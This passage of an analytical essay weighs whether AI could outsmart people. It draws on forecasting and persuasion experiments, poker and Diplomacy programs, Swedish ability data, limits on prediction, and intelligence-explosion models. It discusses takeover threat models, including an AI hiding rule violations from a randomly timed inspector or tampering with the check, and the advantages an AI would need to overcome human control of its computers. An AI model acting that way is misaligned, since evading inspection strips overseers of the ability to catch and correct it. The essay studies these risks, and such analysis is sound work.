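AI did better still in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to a wider field. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in August 2026. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions.

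Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held so far, because AI has drawn level with the best people without clearly passing them. The prediction looks less likely to keep holding than it did in mid-2025, when the professionals had their biggest lead. AI may stay level with the best people if they are already close to the limit of what anyone can foresee, but otherwise another year of similar progress would put it well ahead. The market price was at least as accurate as both AI and the professionals, but it doesn't show how close they are to that limit, because it may itself be far from it.

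AI may also have an advantage if it is only as accurate as people. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) points out that hiring superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. An AI can answer far more cheaply and quickly, so someone choosing among a thousand plans could get a forecast for each. But these forecasts would have to be conditional, such as how a particular party's election win would change the chance of a stock market crash. Alexander lists conditional forecasts among the kinds of question on which AI still has to prove itself.

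### Persuasion

The best-known experiments on persuasion date from 2025 and used models that newer ones have long since overtaken. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4 online. In some debates, the opponent received basic facts about the participant, such as age and political leaning. When GPT-4 had these facts, it was more persuasive than people in about 64% of the debates where the two sides were not equally persuasive. Without them, it did about as well as people. Its human rivals were untrained participants with little reason to try hard.

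Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues addressed the second of those weaknesses in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. Participants took a quiz while a persuader tried to talk them into a particular answer, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Human persuaders could earn a bonus for success. Participants chose the persuader's answer about 68% of the time when the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about 60% of the time when it was a person. The model was more persuasive than people for both right and wrong answers.

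The results for wrong answers bear directly on Narayanan and Kapoor's second prediction, because quiz takers earned less when they answered wrongly. The model had persuaded people to act against their own interests in a small way, and it did so better than paid human rivals. But the rivals weren't professional negotiators or confidence tricksters, and quiz takers lost very little money by getting a question wrong. It is much easier to mislead someone about a fact they don't know than to talk them out of their savings. The experiment is therefore evidence against the belief that people are generally better persuaders than AI, but the prediction about trained people and serious stakes is still largely untested.

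In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues studied what makes an AI persuasive by having 19 models argue about political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. Both mattered more than tailoring the argument to the individual. The most persuasive models made more factual claims, but more of their claims were false.

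That result suggests that an AI persuades partly through speed. A human debater can't recall twenty relevant statistics in half a minute, and a listener can't check them all that quickly. Someone who can postpone the decision and look up the claims is better protected, just as Leela's opponents did better with more time. None of these experiments tested how long this protection would last against repeated attempts at persuasion.

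### Bluffing and bargaining

Poker adds hidden cards and opponents who try to mislead one another. In *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker* (2019), Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm tested their program Pluribus against professionals who had each won more than a million dollars at poker. The professionals played Pluribus five at a time, for a total of 10,000 hands over twelve days, and shared $50,000 according to how well they played. Pluribus won by an average of about five big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per hundred hands, which is a large margin at that level.

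Pluribus learned by playing against copies of itself and didn't adapt to individual opponents. So a machine can bluff experts successfully without any model of what they are like as people. This works in poker because the rules list every possible action, so self-play covers the situations an opponent can create. But a person overseeing an AI can do things that no rulebook lists, such as asking a colleague for a second opinion.

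The board game Diplomacy is closer to real bargaining, because its seven players compete for control of a map of Europe and talk privately between turns, making and breaking alliances. In 2022 Meta anonymously entered its program Cicero in an online league, where it played 40 games. It scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. Its opponents were keen players, but not all were experts.

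Cicero's planning may have contributed more to its wins than its talking did. Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues had people play about two dozen further games against it for *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), and found that it won through strong tactics but was worse than people at deceiving and persuading. Its language model was small by today's standards, so a current system would probably talk much better. Still, the study shows why a system that wins a negotiating game isn't necessarily the better negotiator. Separating negotiating skill from tactics would require an experiment that keeps the quality of the moves the same and varies only who does the talking.

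### Long conflicts with people who are on their guard

In all these contests, people accepted rules that favoured a fast and tireless opponent. The chess players couldn't take a week over a difficult move or consult an engine. The poker professionals weren't allowed to work together against Pluribus. Nobody could win by disconnecting the machine, getting more time or changing what counted as victory. The longest contest between opponents lasted only weeks.

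The research team that attacked KataGo came closest to being an alert group. Its members had time, computing power and a copy of the program, and they beat it even though it would have easily beaten each of them in a normal game. But KataGo couldn't notice that it was under attack, hide, recruit allies or attack first. An AI with the abilities that produced the 2026 proofs might do some of these things, and people might have no copy of it to practise on.

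No AI like that has yet competed for months, with real stakes and no fixed rules, against organised people who know it is working against them. Companies and governments could run smaller versions of this contest safely, for example by giving an AI a secret goal within a simulated organisation and paying the staff to find out what it is. The results would depend heavily on how suspicious the staff were, because people who have been told to look for a plot are harder to outsmart than people doing their ordinary work.

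## How far greater ability turns into influence over people and events

No AI has yet spent years competing with people for money or power, but people compete with one another for both throughout their lives, and Sweden has unusually good records of the results. Military service was compulsory there for decades, so nearly every man born between 1951 and the late 1970s took an intelligence test at about 18. Researchers have matched the scores with what the men went on to do.

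### Chief executives and politicians

Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, studied 1.3 million of these men, about 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. Besides the test scores, they had each man's height and a psychologist's interview rating of qualities such as initiative, persistence and emotional stability. The median chief executive of a large company (one with more than about $1.3 billion in assets) scored higher than 83% of men on the test and 92% on the interview, and was taller than 74%.

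The interview was the strongest predictor of who became a chief executive. It has 58% of the weight in the combined score that best predicts appointments, compared with 31% for the intelligence test and 12% for height. An extra centimetre of height adds nearly as much to that score as an extra IQ point.

The median large-company chief executive scores higher than 95% of men on this combined measure, but the remaining 5% includes more than 60,000 men. About 18,000 of them worked in management, more than a hundred for every large-company chief executive. Large-company chief executives earned about 12 times as much as the rest of the population, and 9.7 times as much after adjusting for the three traits, so the traits account for a factor of only about 1.3. Adams and colleagues conclude that such traits appear to be necessary but not sufficient for reaching the top.

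Swedish politics shows a similar pattern. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) found that average test scores rose at each step from unsuccessful candidate to councillor, mayor and member of parliament. Mayors scored 0.68 SDs above the average man and members of parliament 0.84, which is higher than about 80% of men. Elected politicians' lead over their own brothers was 70% as large as their lead over the population, so family background explains only a small part of the pattern.

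Most of the people with the highest scores worked outside politics and management. Doctors scored highest on the intelligence test among the professions that Dal Bó and colleagues compared. Academic social scientists also outscored mayors and chief executives, but their leadership ratings were among the lowest. Some of these people may never have wanted power, so the data can't show how much they could have gained.

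### Test scores among top earners

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compares the cognitive test scores and pay of 59,000 Swedish men. Average scores rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the population average. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. The University of Amsterdam (2023) reported that luck and social background probably play a large part in pay at the top, and that the findings may not apply to women, other countries or other kinds of ability.

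The Swedish results don't seem to apply to Finland or Norway. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, used very similar Finnish records and found that average scores rose faster and faster towards the top of the pay scale. The Finnish data replace the highest wages with a single figure, which should have made such a rise harder to detect. A later paper by Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Terviö, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), found the same pattern among more than 350,000 men in each country. In his 2023 draft, Terviö called the reason for the difference from Sweden a mystery.

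The studies disagree more about the shape of the curve than about how high top earners score. In all three countries, top earners average roughly 1 standard deviation above the middle. Even in Finland, the average score among the top 1% of earners is only at the 80th percentile, so about a fifth of the men tested scored higher.

Wages may also be a poor measure of what ability can achieve. *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets* (Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström, 2023) found that cognitive test scores in Sweden predict income from capital much better than income from work. Terviö cites Finnish research on patents in which about 7% of men with the top score on visual puzzles were inventors, compared with less than 1% of those below the median. Ability may count for more when success depends less on being promoted.

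### Why a much larger gap could be different

Within the human range, better information processing helps people gain influence but is far from enough. For two reasons, this is weak evidence about a machine far beyond that range.

Differences in ability explain little about who gains influence, partly because so many people are similarly able. When a hundred managers are about as able as the chief executive, ability can't explain who got the job, and luck, connections and timing decide it. If one candidate were far more able than the others, those things would matter less.

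Small effects can also add up over a large gap in ability. The chief executives' advantage of roughly 1 SD in each of the three traits was associated with 1.3 times the pay. If every further advantage of that size multiplied pay by 1.3 again, ten of them would multiply it by nearly 14. Nobody can check this, because no man has an advantage that large, and the true curve might flatten as in Sweden or steepen as in Finland.

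The weight of the interview is harder to reconcile with the claim that better information processing is enough to outsmart people. Boards and voters choose leaders, and they seem to care more about temperament than test scores. A machine might easily appear calm and persistent, but people would still have to trust it with a position, or it would have to achieve its goals without one.

### People and chimpanzees

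The usual example of a much larger gap in ability is the one between people and chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are strong, and they are our closest living relatives, but people decide whether chimpanzees keep their forests. The human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and built on much the same plan. The argument is that if such a limited difference gave people complete control over chimpanzees, an AI as far above people as people are above chimpanzees would have the same control over us.

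The timing of human history is a problem for this argument. People with brains like ours have existed for perhaps 300,000 years, and for most of that time they lived in small bands with stone tools and were no threat to the survival of chimpanzees. Farming, writing and industry came in roughly the last 12,000 years, without any comparable change in the brain. People's present power therefore comes largely from knowledge that earlier generations built up and from a much larger population.

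A person without that knowledge can be helpless. In 1861, the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died of starvation and exhaustion at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people had lived for generations. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

Experiments also suggest that the original difference between humans and chimpanzees may have been fairly specific. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Esther Herrmann and colleagues, 2007) compared 106 chimpanzees with 105 children aged two and a half on the same tests. The children did no better than the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause, but much better on social tasks such as copying a solution from someone else. Older children would have done better on all the tests, but they would also have had more years of learning from other people.

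Culture alone can't explain why humans have so much more influence than chimpanzees, since chimpanzees raised in human homes don't learn algebra. Most plausibly, people are better at learning from one another, and the effects accumulated over thousands of generations. If so, the comparison with chimpanzees is weak evidence about what a single brilliant AI could do in a week.

Human culture may give people less of an advantage over AI in the long run. Language models start with much of that culture because they learn from human writing. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that the culture of advanced AIs would eventually develop much faster than ours, because AIs could share experience directly.

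People also have advantages that chimpanzees never had against humans. They know that companies are building these systems, they can test them, and they can use one AI to watch another. But people harmed chimpanzees mostly by clearing forests for farmland and timber, with little thought for what lived there, rather than by outsmarting them. A powerful AI could likewise harm people through greater resources and indifference, without having to outsmart them.

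### Limits on prediction

Some limits apply to any mind, however much information it processes. Genewein and colleagues list six kinds: physics, the pace of events in real time, the difficulty of moving and shaping matter, ignorance, computational complexity and logic.

The speed of light would limit a very fast mind even on Earth. Light takes about 0.067 seconds to travel halfway round the world, which a mind running at 10,000 times human speed would experience as about 11 minutes. If such a mind were spread across several continents, its parts would spend a long time waiting for messages from each other.

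Prediction has a stricter limit in chaotic systems, where small errors keep multiplying by a constant factor. Suppose a forecaster knows a storm's position to within a kilometre, the error doubles every day, and the forecast is useless once the error passes 1,000 kilometres. Ten doublings multiply the error by 1,024, so the forecast lasts ten days. Knowing the position to within a metre would make it last twenty days, and knowing it to within a millimetre, thirty. Measurements a million times more precise therefore make the forecast only three times as long. More computing alone can't extend it even that much, because computing doesn't supply the missing measurements.

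Heninger (2023) analysed the game of pinball. Uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a bumper, so an uncertainty the size of an atom becomes as large as a bumper after 12 bounces. Someone who knows the starting position about a million times less precisely, to a tenth of a millimetre, can still predict three bounces. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* adds that quantum physics rules out perfectly precise measurement, so some important facts about the future are unknowable at any level of intelligence.

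### Hard problems, missing facts and slow experiments

In computational problems, a large increase in speed can also bring only a small gain. A plan with 40 yes-or-no decisions has about a trillion versions, and each extra decision doubles the number. In the time one computer takes to check them all, a computer a million times faster can check every version of a plan with only about 60 decisions.

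This limit is less firm than the one on prediction. Genewein and colleagues point out that complexity results often describe the worst case, and that approximate solutions tend to be much easier to find. A delivery company, for example, needs a good route, not the shortest possible one. Some supposed limits are also only conjectures. One is the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that a standard family of logic puzzles takes exponentially long to solve in the worst case. Genewein and colleagues list candidate refutations of it among recent AI results. If one of these is correct, better thinking has removed a supposed limit that faster thinking could only have partly offset.

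An agent can also reach its goal without solving a hard problem. No computer could try every possible 128-bit encryption key, but an attacker who tricks an employee into revealing the key doesn't need to. Similarly, a system that can't deduce what a committee decided in private may be able to ask someone who was there.

Slow experiments are harder to get round. A trial of five-year survival takes five years, unless researchers find an earlier sign that predicts survival or can simulate the disease well enough. Genewein and colleagues doubt that such simulations will always be possible for organisms, economies or societies. They also concede that their list doesn't settle whether a superintelligence could do any particular thing, such as curing ageing.

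### Marginal returns to intelligence

In 2024, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested discussing these limits in terms of "the marginal returns to intelligence". A marginal return is what one more unit of something adds when everything else stays the same. For example, a tenth cook adds little to a kitchen with one stove. Amodei asked how much being smarter helps with a given task, and what holds up progress once intelligence is plentiful.

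In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) models research as a set of tasks, some done by people and others by machines, that share a fixed budget. In his main example, a slow task delays the whole project.

Suppose machine tasks take a third of the budget, and AI makes all of them infinitely productive. A third of the total delay disappears, so progress is 1.5 times as fast. Spending the money saved on human tasks gives another factor of 1.5. Progress is then 2.25 times as fast overall, and making the machines more intelligent cannot raise that figure.

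By the same reasoning, the maximum speed-up in other cases is 1 divided by the square of the share of spending that AI doesn't take over.

| Tasks that infinitely productive AI performs | Share of spending on the other tasks | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the machine tasks | 5/6 | 1.44 times |
| All machine tasks | 2/3 | 2.25 times |
| All machine tasks and a quarter of the human ones | 1/2 | 4 times |
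| All machine tasks and 90% of the human ones | 1/15 | 225 times |

In this model, taking over more kinds of task soon matters more than getting better at the same ones. To make progress ten times as fast, AI would have to take over about half of the human tasks, however good it was at the rest.

The results depend heavily on how much slow tasks hold up fast ones. Jones takes his value for this from an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields, but that study compared researchers in teams, not machines. He also notes that his computer takes a minute to do calculations that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate.

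The model's main weakness is that its list of tasks is fixed. A sufficiently capable system might find a method that doesn't need the slow task. Jones expects enormous gains in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, and possibly modest ones in drug development and particle physics. The AI proofs of 2026 fit his prediction for mathematics.

A plan to gain power also has slow steps, because people have to sign contracts and deliver equipment. Other people are most likely to notice the plan during those weeks of waiting.

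### What an advantage would have to consist of

People face all of these limits too, and an agent only has to do better than its opponents to win a contest. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that chaos restricts what an AI could do, but denies that this would prevent it from outsmarting humanity. One reason, given by a commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, is that a capable planner would choose plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things. Pinball players do this when they trap the ball on a flipper before aiming. One reader of *You can't predict a game of pinball* objects that the ball's unpredictability doesn't show how skilled even a human player could become.

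An agent can also succeed by knowing only the odds. According to The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts that AI might give accurate ranges of probability for events in complex systems, but argues that some of those ranges will never narrow much. A casino makes money without narrowing its probabilities at all. On a roulette wheel with 37 pockets, it wins an even-money bet 51.4% of the time, and after 10,000 equal bets it is ahead with a probability of more than 99%. But this works only for an agent that can keep going after losing many single bets. An AI that would be shut down after its first failed attempt couldn't rely on a small advantage in this way.

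People can also make themselves unpredictable. Suppose an inspector rolls a die every morning and checks an AI's work whenever it shows a six. However intelligent the AI is, it can't predict which days the inspector will check, and if it breaks the rules on ten different days, it has an 84% chance of doing so on at least one inspection day. To avoid being caught, it would have to hide the violation well enough that the inspector missed it, or tamper with the die. Greater intelligence could help it do either.

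To outsmart people, an AI would need an advantage in something that better thinking can improve, such as finding flaws in software or working out what an official will believe. The advantage would have to be large enough to overcome those people start with, including legal authority and physical control of the computers, just as the chess engine Leela had to make up for a missing rook. It would also have to take effect before people could respond. Finally, the AI would need a way to get what thinking can't replace, such as a laboratory or the cooperation of a workforce.

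Breaking into a bank's network could meet all these conditions, because almost every step is computation and the attacker can practise on copies of the software. Controlling a country for ten years is much harder, because it depends on the cooperation of millions of people and on events that nobody can foresee. An AI would repeatedly need to recover from surprises before its opponents could exploit them, and it would need enough reserves to survive the ones it handled badly.

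## Whether a small lead at building AI is enough

An AI that is slightly better than people at designing AI systems may build a successor that is better still, and a long enough chain of successors could end with a system that has every advantage it needs to outsmart people. The first AI in the chain wouldn't need to be able to outsmart people itself. It could be a specialist, no better than people at strategy or persuasion.

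### Good's machine and Chalmers's premises

The idea comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

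Good's definition requires an ultraintelligent machine to surpass people even at poetry and cross-examination, but his argument for an intelligence explosion depends only on the machine's skill as a designer. He thought machines were faster and more accurate than people at routine calculation, but that people had more imagination. If designing AI takes imagination, a lead in calculation alone wouldn't start an explosion.

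Chalmers (2010) made the argument more precise in *The Singularity*. His central assumption, the "proportionality thesis", is that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If people build a system 10% more intelligent than themselves, that system could then build one 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. The 49th system would be more than 100 times as intelligent as the people who built the first. With a 1% lead, reaching that level would take 463 systems.

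This version needs a scale on which "10% more intelligent" means something, and IQ isn't such a scale. Chalmers therefore also gives a version that doesn't mention intelligence. It has three premises:

1. Some capacity, G, is self-amplifying, which means that any increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G.
2. People can create systems that have more G than people do.
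3. Some other capacity that people care about, H, rises with G, at least in the sense that a large enough increase in G always produces some increase in H.

If all three hold, G explodes, and so H does too, unless something stops the designers from using their abilities, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to build a successor. Chalmers suggests programming ability as G and some particular reasoning ability as H. He thinks the chain could begin with a system far below human level overall, provided it could improve itself, though he isn't sure such a system will ever exist.

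A small lead is enough here only because of the first premise. If returns diminished, Chalmers notes, a 10% gain might lead to a gain of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, and the total gain would never exceed about 21%. He thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he finds proportionality plausible because small differences between human designers can have huge effects. He suggests that Alan Turing's design ability led to the computer, while an average person's would have led to nothing important. This example shows that ability can matter enormously for one invention, but the premise requires each generation of designers to find the next step no harder, relative to its ability, than the last generation did.

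The premises also leave out how long each generation takes. If each one takes three months to build and train, 49 generations take more than 12 years. Chalmers expects later generations to come faster because the designers will run on faster hardware. But progress will speed up only if the designers improve faster than their work gets harder.

### A model of the feedback loop

Economists have a simple model of research that makes this comparison. Let S be the level of AI software, measured so that S doubles when the same performance needs half as much computing power. Let E be the research effort that goes into improving it. Then:

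growth rate of S = constant × E^λ × S^(−β)

- λ says how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice the effort makes progress twice as fast. It is lower if extra researchers duplicate one another's work.
- β says how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of S halves the growth rate that the same effort can produce.

While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AIs do all of it on a fixed set of computers, each doubling of S lets a company run twice as many AI researchers, so E grows in proportion to S. The growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(λ−β), and whether it rises or falls depends on the ratio r = λ/β. If r is above 1, each doubling of S takes less time than the one before. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, and if r is below 1, each takes longer than the one before.

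AI improves AI in all three cases. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate* points out that this is a positive feedback loop, and that such loops produce accelerating growth only under certain conditions. A savings account is also a positive feedback loop, because last year's interest earns interest this year, but the balance grows by the same percentage every year.

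In the table, β is 1 and the first doubling takes six months.

| | r = 1.2 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| First three doublings | 6, 5.2 and 4.5 months | 6, 7.4 and 9.1 months |
| Total growth after one year | 4.5-fold | 3.5-fold |
| After two years | 38-fold | 9-fold |
| After three years | 1,800-fold | 18-fold |

The two cases would be hard to tell apart in the first year, but they differ a hundredfold by the end of the third. Taken literally, r = 1.2 leads to infinitely many doublings within four years, so growth would have to reach some limit before then.

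Suppose an AI company gets 10% more research effort out of the same software because its AIs are slightly better at the job. With r = 1.2, its starting rate of progress rises by 12% (1.1^1.2 is about 1.12), and the first doubling takes 5.4 months instead of 6. With r = 0.7, the rate rises by 7% and the doubling takes 5.6 months. The first doubling comes slightly sooner in both cases, but whether growth accelerates depends on r.

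The same edge could still decide a race between two developers. If one keeps its 10% advantage for three years, it ends up 15 times ahead of the other when r is 1.2, but only 14% ahead when r is 0.7. Real rivals copy one another's methods and hire one another's staff, which would narrow the gap.

So if AI researchers become 10% better than human ones, companies can copy them, which matters more than the 10% because research effort then starts to rise as the software improves. This requires AIs that can do the whole job. If people still have to do part of it, that part will slow down the rest, as in Jones's model of research.

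### Estimates of r

When software has improved at a steady rate while research effort grew, r is the number of times software efficiency doubled divided by the number of times effort doubled. For example, five doublings in efficiency and four in effort give an r of 1.25. Using evidence of this kind, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that r could well be above 1.

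Later that year, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a range for r of 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of about 1.2. They estimated about a 60% chance that the feedback loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time.

The range for r, from 0.4 to 3.6, is very wide. With β at 1, each doubling takes about 1.5 times as long as the last if r is 0.4, and about a sixth as long if r is 3.6. One commenter worried that the formal presentation would lead readers to think the estimates meaningfully constrain the forecast.

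*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* supports that worry. Its estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and language models fall on both sides of 1. The data are also poor, because researchers can measure the inputs and outputs of software research only very imperfectly. Companies could learn more by running experiments that vary the inputs and measure the results.

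AI Futures Project objects that Davidson and Houlden convert every improvement into an equivalent number of extra workers, which treats better thinking as if it were more thinking. The project prefers to measure research taste, because it expects better choices of experiment to drive any intelligence explosion.

Its December 2025 model includes a test of whether better taste alone would be enough. The test assumes that AI already does all the research, and that nobody adds computers or improves the AI's coding. It measures how long each doubling of AI's speedup of software research takes. The result depends on how much more the best human researchers get from each experiment than median ones do, how quickly AI's taste improves, and how quickly ideas get harder to find. With the middle estimates, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, so progress doesn't accelerate on its own. This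 is close to the r = 0.7 column in the table, where doublings take 23% longer. When the model drew its estimates at random from their plausible ranges, doublings got faster in 38% of the runs.

In the project's earlier forecast, published with its *AI 2027* scenario, each doubling took only about 70% as long as the one before. The forecast changed mostly because of new estimates of how quickly AI's taste improves. Overall progress could still be fast even with slower doublings in this test, because real companies keep buying computers. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, still gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year of fully automated coding.

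The project has changed its inputs twice since then. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added the time it takes to retrain a model before a new method can take effect, which made very fast growth less likely. Lifland also raised by about a tenth his estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves, because of a forthcoming test of that taste. He now thinks the best human researchers get 4 times as much from each experiment as the median ones, up from 3.7. Both changes to his estimates make acceleration more likely.

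In November, after METR reported how much faster Anthropic was progressing, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecasts earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). All six now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. Even the most bullish had previously given it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

An earlier date doesn't directly raise r, but it is some evidence about it. In the December 2025 model, 17% of all runs accelerated at least as strongly as in the *AI 2027* forecast, compared with 35% of the runs in which a superhuman coder arrived in 2027. Assumptions that make AI helpful to research early on also make the later feedback stronger.

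### Three imaginary companies

How much research would speed up on the day AI takes it over is a separate question from the value of r. Greenblatt and Lifland approach it in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* by comparing three companies with the same total amount of computing.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | One week | One year | 50 years |
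| Staff | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Researchers | None better than today's median | As at a leading AI company | All world-class |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 copies of an AI that matches the best human researcher and works 50 times as fast. It has a huge advantage over the best people in speed and volume, but none in quality.

Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large, so he expects AutomatedCorp to make progress at least ten times faster than NormalCorp, and his best guess is twenty times. Anyone who thinks that SlowCorp would be much slower than NormalCorp, but AutomatedCorp hardly faster, has to explain why today's staffing happens to be at the point where extra researchers stop helping.

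He supports this by imagining aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people and whose best researchers are only as good as our median ones. They could make the same comparison, with something like a human company in place of the automated one. They would be wrong to conclude that faster, better researchers would barely help, at least if human companies do make much faster progress than theirs would.

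Greenblatt and Lifland also consider why the two steps might differ. They made SlowCorp's staff only a fifth the size of NormalCorp's but AutomatedCorp's 50 times larger, because people in large teams get in each other's way. A week is very little time for people to start anything, so a reader can give SlowCorp two weeks instead. Losing its few best researchers may also hurt a company more than an unlimited supply of them would help.

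The most important possible difference is in the balance between researchers and computers. A wheat farmer with a hundredth of the usual water loses most of the crop, but a hundred times the usual water hardly helps, because the land is the same size. Suppose that research speed is 2 / (1/L + 1/C), where L is research labour and C is computing power, both relative to today. A company that cuts only its labour to a tenth works at 18% of its former speed, while one that multiplies only its labour by ten works 1.8 times as fast, and no amount of extra labour can more than double the speed. In this example, SlowCorp slows down far more than AutomatedCorp speeds up. A company that can buy both researchers and computers will tend to keep them in balance, so this asymmetry would not be a coincidence.

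Greenblatt doubts that this matters much. Companies can't just pay for much faster or better employees, so labour may be scarcer than a balanced budget would suggest. The field has also increased its use of computing more than ten-million-fold since 2012, and researchers made progress throughout. This shows that they can adapt to very different amounts of computing over a decade. An automated company would have to adapt within months, although its researchers would have decades of thinking time to work out how.

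Both of his figures are guesses, but if they are roughly right, a large one-off jump could matter even with r below 1. In the r = 0.7 column, if research is 20 times as fast from the first day, the first doubling takes nine days instead of six months. Each later doubling takes longer than the one before, but the company still gets through about 11 in a year, which would have taken more than five years at a steady pace of one every six months. Greenblatt also finds it hard to see how returns could be poor enough to stop a twentyfold speed-up from producing at least three years of AI progress in one.

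### Harder ideas and scarce computers

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that forecasts of this kind rest on "undersupported" assumptions about growth, and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom has overcome the case for scepticism. He gives several reasons, including that good ideas become harder to find, that a single slow step can hold up a whole process, and that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance.

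The first of these reasons is less damaging than it sounds, because ideas can get much harder to find without bringing r below 1. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of transistors on a chip had come to take more than 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. But density doubled about 20 times over that period, while the effort doubled only about four times, which gives an r of about 5 for chips. AI software may well have a lower r than chips, but finding out requires measurements of AI software.

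Thorstad is right that the burden of proof is on those who predict an explosion. They need evidence that r is above 1, and the estimates don't provide it. But the estimates don't show that r is below 1 either, so they can't support a confident forecast of no explosion.

His point about slow steps applies to computing power, since AI researchers can think of an experiment in seconds but then have to wait for computers to run it. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied how four AI companies combined researchers and computers between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, enough extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computers, but if it is below 1, they can't, and progress soon hits a ceiling, as in the example with wheat.

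Their two models gave opposite answers. The first counted a company's total computing power for research and put the elasticity at about 2.6. The second measured that computing power against the size of the largest current models, on the assumption that useful experiments have to be nearly as large. It put the elasticity at about zero, which would mean that extra researchers add almost nothing without extra computers. Neither estimate is very certain, because the data came from only four companies, but the contrast between them shows why it matters whether small experiments reliably predict what will work in large models. If they do, scarce computers are much less of an obstacle.

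Better software also reduces the computing power needed for an experiment of a given quality. Greenblatt and Lifland suppose that by the time AI takes over research, a company could train a model about as good as GPT-4 in a week on 100 chips, so it could run many such experiments at once. But if the important questions are about the newest and largest models, the experiments will grow as the models do.

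Better research taste is another way around the bottleneck, because it lets a researcher learn more from each experiment. AI Futures Project expects faster coding to matter less, and better taste to matter more, as computing for experiments runs short. If so, a lead in rate and volume would speed up AI research for a while, but a lasting explosion would need gains in quality.

### From AI research to other skills

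Even if AI's skill at AI research amplifies itself and grows explosively, AI could still be worse than people at everything else. Chalmers calls this a "correlation obstacle" and considers it an open question how much other abilities would improve along with that skill.

His third premise is also weaker than it looks, because it guarantees that enough G will bring some increase in H without specifying how much G is enough. The premise would hold if, for example, negotiating skill rose by one point each time skill at AI research doubled. The 1,800-fold gain in the table would then add about 11 points to negotiating skill, and the 18-fold gain about four. Whether 11 points would make a mediocre negotiator irresistible depends on how negotiation works, which the growth model doesn't cover. Thorstad's observation about linear gains from exponential growth is most relevant here.

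Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that most other skills would hardly improve until companies put their AIs to work in the world. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. In Reed's view, AI systems improving themselves inside a datacentre would keep getting better at tests without getting better at the skills the tests are meant to measure. He notes that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks. He expects the problem to be worse in other fields, because automatic checking works best in programming.

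He starts from the claim that AIs get good at what they can practise. The internet holds an enormous record of programming work, but only descriptions of most other jobs and advice about them, so learning faster from each example doesn't help with those jobs. There is no GitHub, he writes, for "winning a knife fight" or for raising money from investors. Claude, for instance, could write compellingly about the strategy of the card game Dominion without playing it very well.

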